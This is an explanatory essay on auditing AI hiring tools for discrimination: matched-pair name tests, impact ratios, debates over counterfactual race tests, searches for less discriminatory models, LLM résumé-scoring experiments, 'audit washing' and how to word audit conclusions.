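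The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This requirement does not cover employers' screening tools. The auditor gives an overall opinion, which can be negative, and the company must carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not. New York City's Local Law 144 requires neither an overall opinion nor a response from the company, so an employer can publish the same poor impact ratio every year without explaining it.

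### The Workday lawsuit

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no law requires it to publish. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He had applied without success for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its software. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

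Most obviously, the case could reveal whether the software's recommendations differ by age, which New York's audits leave out. Before a trial, each side can ask the court to make the other hand over relevant documents and data. The applicants' experts could then compare recommendations by age for each employer and each job, whereas a New York audit may show only a pooled figure. They could also learn which cut-offs employers had chosen and how often recruiters had overruled the software. The public might still see little of this, since the court can keep commercial records confidential and the parties can settle before trial.

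## What a pass or a fail shows

Judges, employers and rejected applicants who read an audit usually want to know more than the auditor measured, such as whether an employer discriminates or a tool is fair. Drawing either conclusion from a matched-pair test or a comparison of selection rates requires further inferences, several of which are unsound.

### From a disparity in matched pairs to discrimination

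Suppose software advances only the man in 60 of 1,000 matched pairs and only the woman in 20. McNemar's statistic is 19, which would be very unlikely by chance, so the auditor has strong evidence that the signal of sex changed the decisions on these applications. Barach points out that when changing a field flips a decision, this shows an influence within the model, not a cause in the world outside it. Influence within the model is usually what matters for a claim of disparate treatment, because the complaint is about how the software treated the applicant.

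The auditor has to compare the right versions. When Webster compared named résumés with a nameless one, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an underqualified applicant 8 to 24 points lower under every name. The white man's version lost 21 points and the Black man's lost 19, so a lower score than the nameless version doesn't show that the model prefers one race. The white woman's version lost only 8, but testing whether that difference is real requires comparing the named versions directly.

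### Can an auditor vary race alone?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea behind matched-pair tests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that these tests treat race like a medical treatment, which an experimenter can give or withhold without changing anything else about the patient. Most academics say they see race as a social category that grew out of slavery, segregation and immigration law, and skin colour and names as only its signs. On this view, changing the sign also changes what the rest of the application means to its reader.

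Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, give the example of a prosecutor who reads that police arrested a Black suspect and a white suspect in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The files match, but the prosecutor would expect to find the Black suspect there and would be surprised by the white one. Making the suspects alike in one respect has made them different in another. (Heckman and Siegelman's objection concerned qualities that a résumé leaves out, while this one would apply even to a complete file.)

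Kohler-Hausmann adds that a causal effect is not enough to show discrimination. If an employer rejects people because of their freckles, there is no special reason to outlaw it. If a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs in identical skirts, and employers reject the man more often, people will call that sex discrimination only if they think employers should accept men in skirts. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the related claim that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that fairness tests built on such comparisons may require an incoherent theory of race.

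Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an auditor can learn how an employer responds to race by changing only a signal of race, not anyone's actual race. Similarly, a researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can test whether authenticity raises a painting's price by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer. This test works even though the value of authenticity is also a social convention.

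*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a summary of many more specific facts, just as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can show the bird red without showing it a particular shade. On this account, a name test measures the effect of race if other ways of changing the underlying facts would have about the same effect. An auditor can partly check this by repeating the test with clubs or colleges instead of names.

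Leavitt (2026) gives the most useful reply for auditors in *Which Effect of Race?*, arguing that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect requires everything else to be equal. A study of French employers isolated religion by comparing a Senegalese Muslim with a Senegalese Christian, but the public argument in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. A researcher could instead let the other traits vary as they do between the real groups. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters both ways. The voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were equal, but a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity.

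An audit of the program that rejects anyone with a long employment gap can produce two different results. If the auditor gives the man and the woman the same work history, the effect of sex is zero. If the auditor lets the histories differ as they do among real applicants, 90 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women advance, an effect of 30 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the first is relevant to disparate treatment and the second to disparate impact.

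*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) proposes a method between the two. To examine a woman's rejected loan application, the auditor would estimate what her salary and savings would have been had she been a man, then compare her with men whose finances match that estimate. This responds to the objection, but the result depends on the auditor's estimate of how sex affects salaries and savings, which the lender will dispute.

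The objection does little to weaken a failed name test as evidence of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can be such evidence, because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject empirical tests. American law also uses a test close to the auditor's method. In a 2020 decision quoted by Mossé and colleagues, the Supreme Court described the Title VII test as changing "one thing at a time" to see if the outcome changes. The objection does give auditors good reason to state which facts the paired applications share and why people alike in those facts should get the same decision. Few would dispute the relevance of a nursing licence, but a criminal record or a home address is more contentious.

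### From no disparity in matched pairs to fairness

Software can ignore names and still put a group at a disadvantage through something else. Suppose a program never reads an applicant's name but adds ten points if the application mentions a team sport, which has nothing to do with the job. The cut-off is 70. Among 100 men and 100 women, half of each group would score 75 without the bonus and half 65. At both levels, 40 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women mention a sport, so 70 men and 55 women pass, where 50 of each would have passed without the bonus.

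| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Advance without the bonus | 50 | 50 |
| Advance only because of the bonus | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 55 |

The women's impact ratio is 0.79, although the two groups are equally qualified. If the auditor swaps the names on all 200 applications, no decisions change. Gaebler and colleagues describe a name-blind system of this kind and conclude that passing a name test offers "limited assurances". The auditor would need selection rates, or a pair of applications that differed in the sport, to find the fault.

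### From an unequal selection rate to wrongdoing

A low impact ratio also does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. Suppose 90 per cent of male applicants and 70 per cent of female applicants have a driving licence, and an employer's software rejects everyone without one. The ratio is 0.78. The employer has a strong defence if the job is driving a van, but the rule is much harder to justify if the job is answering the phone. The auditor therefore needs to know what the job involves and, if the software scores applicants, whether people with higher scores do the job better.

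Even a job-related rule can be unlawful under Title VII if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, analysed 15 American lawsuits, settlements and complaints about algorithms, and listed finding such an alternative first among the problems researchers could help solve. The question of an alternative is central to cases like the one against SafeRent, whose tenant-screening scores allegedly had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. It doesn't arise in the case against the tutoring company iTutor, because the EEOC alleged that its recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which is disparate treatment whatever the selection rates. Both cases ended in settlements.

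An auditor with the training data can search for an alternative in this way:

1. Decide beforehand how to measure effectiveness and how much loss, if any, is acceptable.
2. Build many candidate models. Remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap, change the outcome that the model predicts, give the inputs different weights, or move the cut-off for everyone.
3. Calculate each model's effectiveness and impact ratio on records that it was not trained on.
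4. Test the best candidates again on fresh records, because the winner among hundreds of models probably had some luck.

The search might produce these invented results for a sales job:

| Model | Selected people who did the job well | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| In use now | 70% | 0.72 |
| Same model without length of commute | 70% | 0.81 |
| Retrained to predict sales in place of managers' ratings | 68% | 0.88 |
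| Retrained to equalise selection rates | 60% | 0.98 |

Dropping the commute does not make the model less effective, so an employer that refused to do it would be in a weak position. The sales model is slightly less effective, and a court would have to decide whether it is close enough to count as equally effective. The last model is clearly less effective. An auditor should report the whole table and note that the middle column covers only people the employer hired.

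Changing the predicted outcome can matter more than adjusting the inputs. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined became much less biased when its makers stopped predicting cost alone. A failed search for a better model proves less than a successful one, because an auditor who tried ten models with the same inputs and target may well have missed a better one. The search also carries a legal risk. Chien and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether designing a system with race in mind is disparate treatment, even when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. It is safer to use race only to compare finished models that don't take it as an input.

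### From the test to the system in use

An audit result applies to the version that the auditor tested. In Webster's study, Google's slower Gemini model scored the underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower than its faster one, so an employer that changed a single setting would have been using a different tool. Scores from the same model can also change. Webster submitted every résumé three times, and scores shifted significantly between rounds in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, compared with about two expected by chance.

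Changing the cut-off can reverse the direction of a gap. When GPT-3.5 rated 801 real teaching applications from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a 5 but less likely to get at least a 4, and there was almost no gap at 3 or above. Gaebler and colleagues warn that these estimates are imprecise, but they show why a finding that the model favours minority applicants needs to include the cut-off. The two pymetrics studies suggest that a new pool of applicants can have a similar effect.

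Human reviewers can create a disparity that the software did not. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and recruiters then advance 20 of the rejected men and 4 of the rejected women. The final rates are 70 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.77. Recruiters can also miss bias in the software, though employers often hope they will notice it. Webster cites an experiment in which about 60 per cent of people using a biased hiring algorithm failed to recognise the bias, even after being prompted to look for it.

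*The Audit Decides the Verdict* concludes that "an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests", so a model that passes when it rates applicants one at a time still needs a separate test if the employer has it rank them. Barach expects the general pattern found in models that researchers trained themselves to carry over to commercial systems, but not the size of the effects.

### From fairness to usefulness

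A tool that gives every applicant a score of 92 will pass any test of bias, because its impact ratio is 1 and both applicants in every matched pair get the same score. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and tested for it in June 2025 in 13 model versions across eight AI chat services.

The first experiment tested for bias with three fictitious résumés, for a finance director, a human resources manager and the head of a fraud department. Grok 3 gave the first two the same average score under every name as with no name at all. The second experiment tested competence. Webster submitted each nameless résumé for the other two jobs as well as its own, to see whether the models noticed the mismatch. These are two models' scores for the human resources job:

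| Résumé | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 83 | 92 |
| Bank call-centre manager | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Webster then submitted two résumés for the finance job, both from service workers with no relevant experience. One was plain, and the other was full of financial terms used absurdly, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the plain one 15 and the absurd one 92. A version of Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores.

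The evidence against Grok 3 is good, though slightly weaker than Webster suggests. A model that gives an irrelevant résumé 15 can tell something about applicants, even if it mostly counts words. Grok 3 also scored low on a standard measure of consistency, which Webster takes to mean that it is unreliable. But that measure can be low because a model gives nearly everyone the same score, and Grok 3's repeated scores for the nameless résumés hardly varied. The test used only three résumés and free consumer services rather than hiring products, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

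Bias tests cannot distinguish a tool that evaluates applicants fairly from one that doesn't evaluate them at all, so an auditor should also submit some plainly unsuitable applications and check that the tool rejects them. American discrimination law would not require this check, because an employer doesn't have to show that a tool is related to the job if it has no disparate impact. A useless tool still harms the employer and the good applicants it rejects.

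### How far a pass should move a reader

How much a pass means depends on how often a faulty tool would also have passed. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all hiring tools are sound, advancing 50 per cent of men and of women, and that the other half are faulty, advancing 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. An auditor tests one tool on 100 men and 100 women. A test of that size has a power of only 30 per cent, so a faulty tool passes 70 per cent of the time, while a sound one passes 95 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a tool that passed is sound:

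P(sound | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.58

A pass on the small test should raise the reader's estimate that the tool is sound from 50 to 58 per cent. With 390 people in each group, a faulty tool would pass only 20 per cent of the time, so a pass would raise the estimate to 83 per cent. A fail on the small test is more informative than a pass. It would raise the chance that the tool is faulty from 50 to 86 per cent, because sound tools rarely fail. The starting figure of 50 per cent is an assumption, and a reader who trusts the vendor more or less than that should change it.

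### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for publicising a limited audit as if it had cleared the company. HireVue's press release about the ORCAA audit is the standard example. According to Brookings, vendors are tempted to do this because they all claim to have unbiased models and employers find it hard to tell them apart, so any certificate helps to sell the product. Financial auditors risk their reputations, as Ernst & Young found after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. Algorithm auditors risk less, because rejected applicants seldom know that software treated them unfairly, and discrimination seldom bankrupts a company.

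A vendor can also mislead readers without saying anything false. In the example above, suppose the vendor commissions three independent audits of 100 men and 100 women and publishes only one that the tool passed. About 97 per cent of faulty tools would pass at least one of the three, so the published pass should raise a reader's confidence that the tool is not faulty only from 50 to 51 per cent. The reader cannot make this correction without knowing about the other two audits.

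There is still a reasonable case for imperfect audits. The hiring that software replaces is biased too. Brookings cites a 2017 review of 28 studies that found no fall in discrimination against Black applicants over 25 years. Brookings also argues that even the HireVue audit was slightly more open than a private review and may have led to improvements. Small vendors without their own experts, it adds, can learn from an outside auditor. The case is strongest when the auditor publishes the numbers and states what the audit didn't cover. The 2020 pymetrics report listed what it had left out, so readers knew which questions remained open. A "pass" published without these details gives readers nothing to check, and it can do harm if an employer takes it as a reason to stop looking for problems.

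### How to word a conclusion

An auditor can avoid most of these errors by reporting what was tested, how uncertain the result is and which conclusions it does not support. Words such as "fair", "unbiased" and "compliant" are best left out. For an invented tool that passes one test and fails another, the conclusion might read:

> In September 2026 the auditor tested version 4.2 of the software at the employer's cut-off of 70 for sales jobs. In 1,500 matched pairs that differed only in a man's or a woman's name, the software advanced only the man in 41 and only the woman in 38. The gap was 0.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval: −1.0 to 1.4), within the tolerance of 2 points set on 1 August. Names therefore had little or no average effect on these decisions, but the auditor did not test other signs of sex. From January to June, the same version assessed 2,400 real applicants of known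 sex. It advanced 540 of 1,200 men and 420 of 1,200 women, an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the standard of 0.8. The gap was 10 points (95 per cent interval: 6 to 14), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Including another 310 applicants whose sex was not recorded could raise or lower the ratio. The auditor did not examine whether scores predict sales performance, whether a less discriminatory model would work as well, or what recruiters do with the scores, and therefore makes no finding on whether the employer has broken the law. The results apply only to this version, this cut-off and these jobs, and the employer should repeat both tests if any of them changes.
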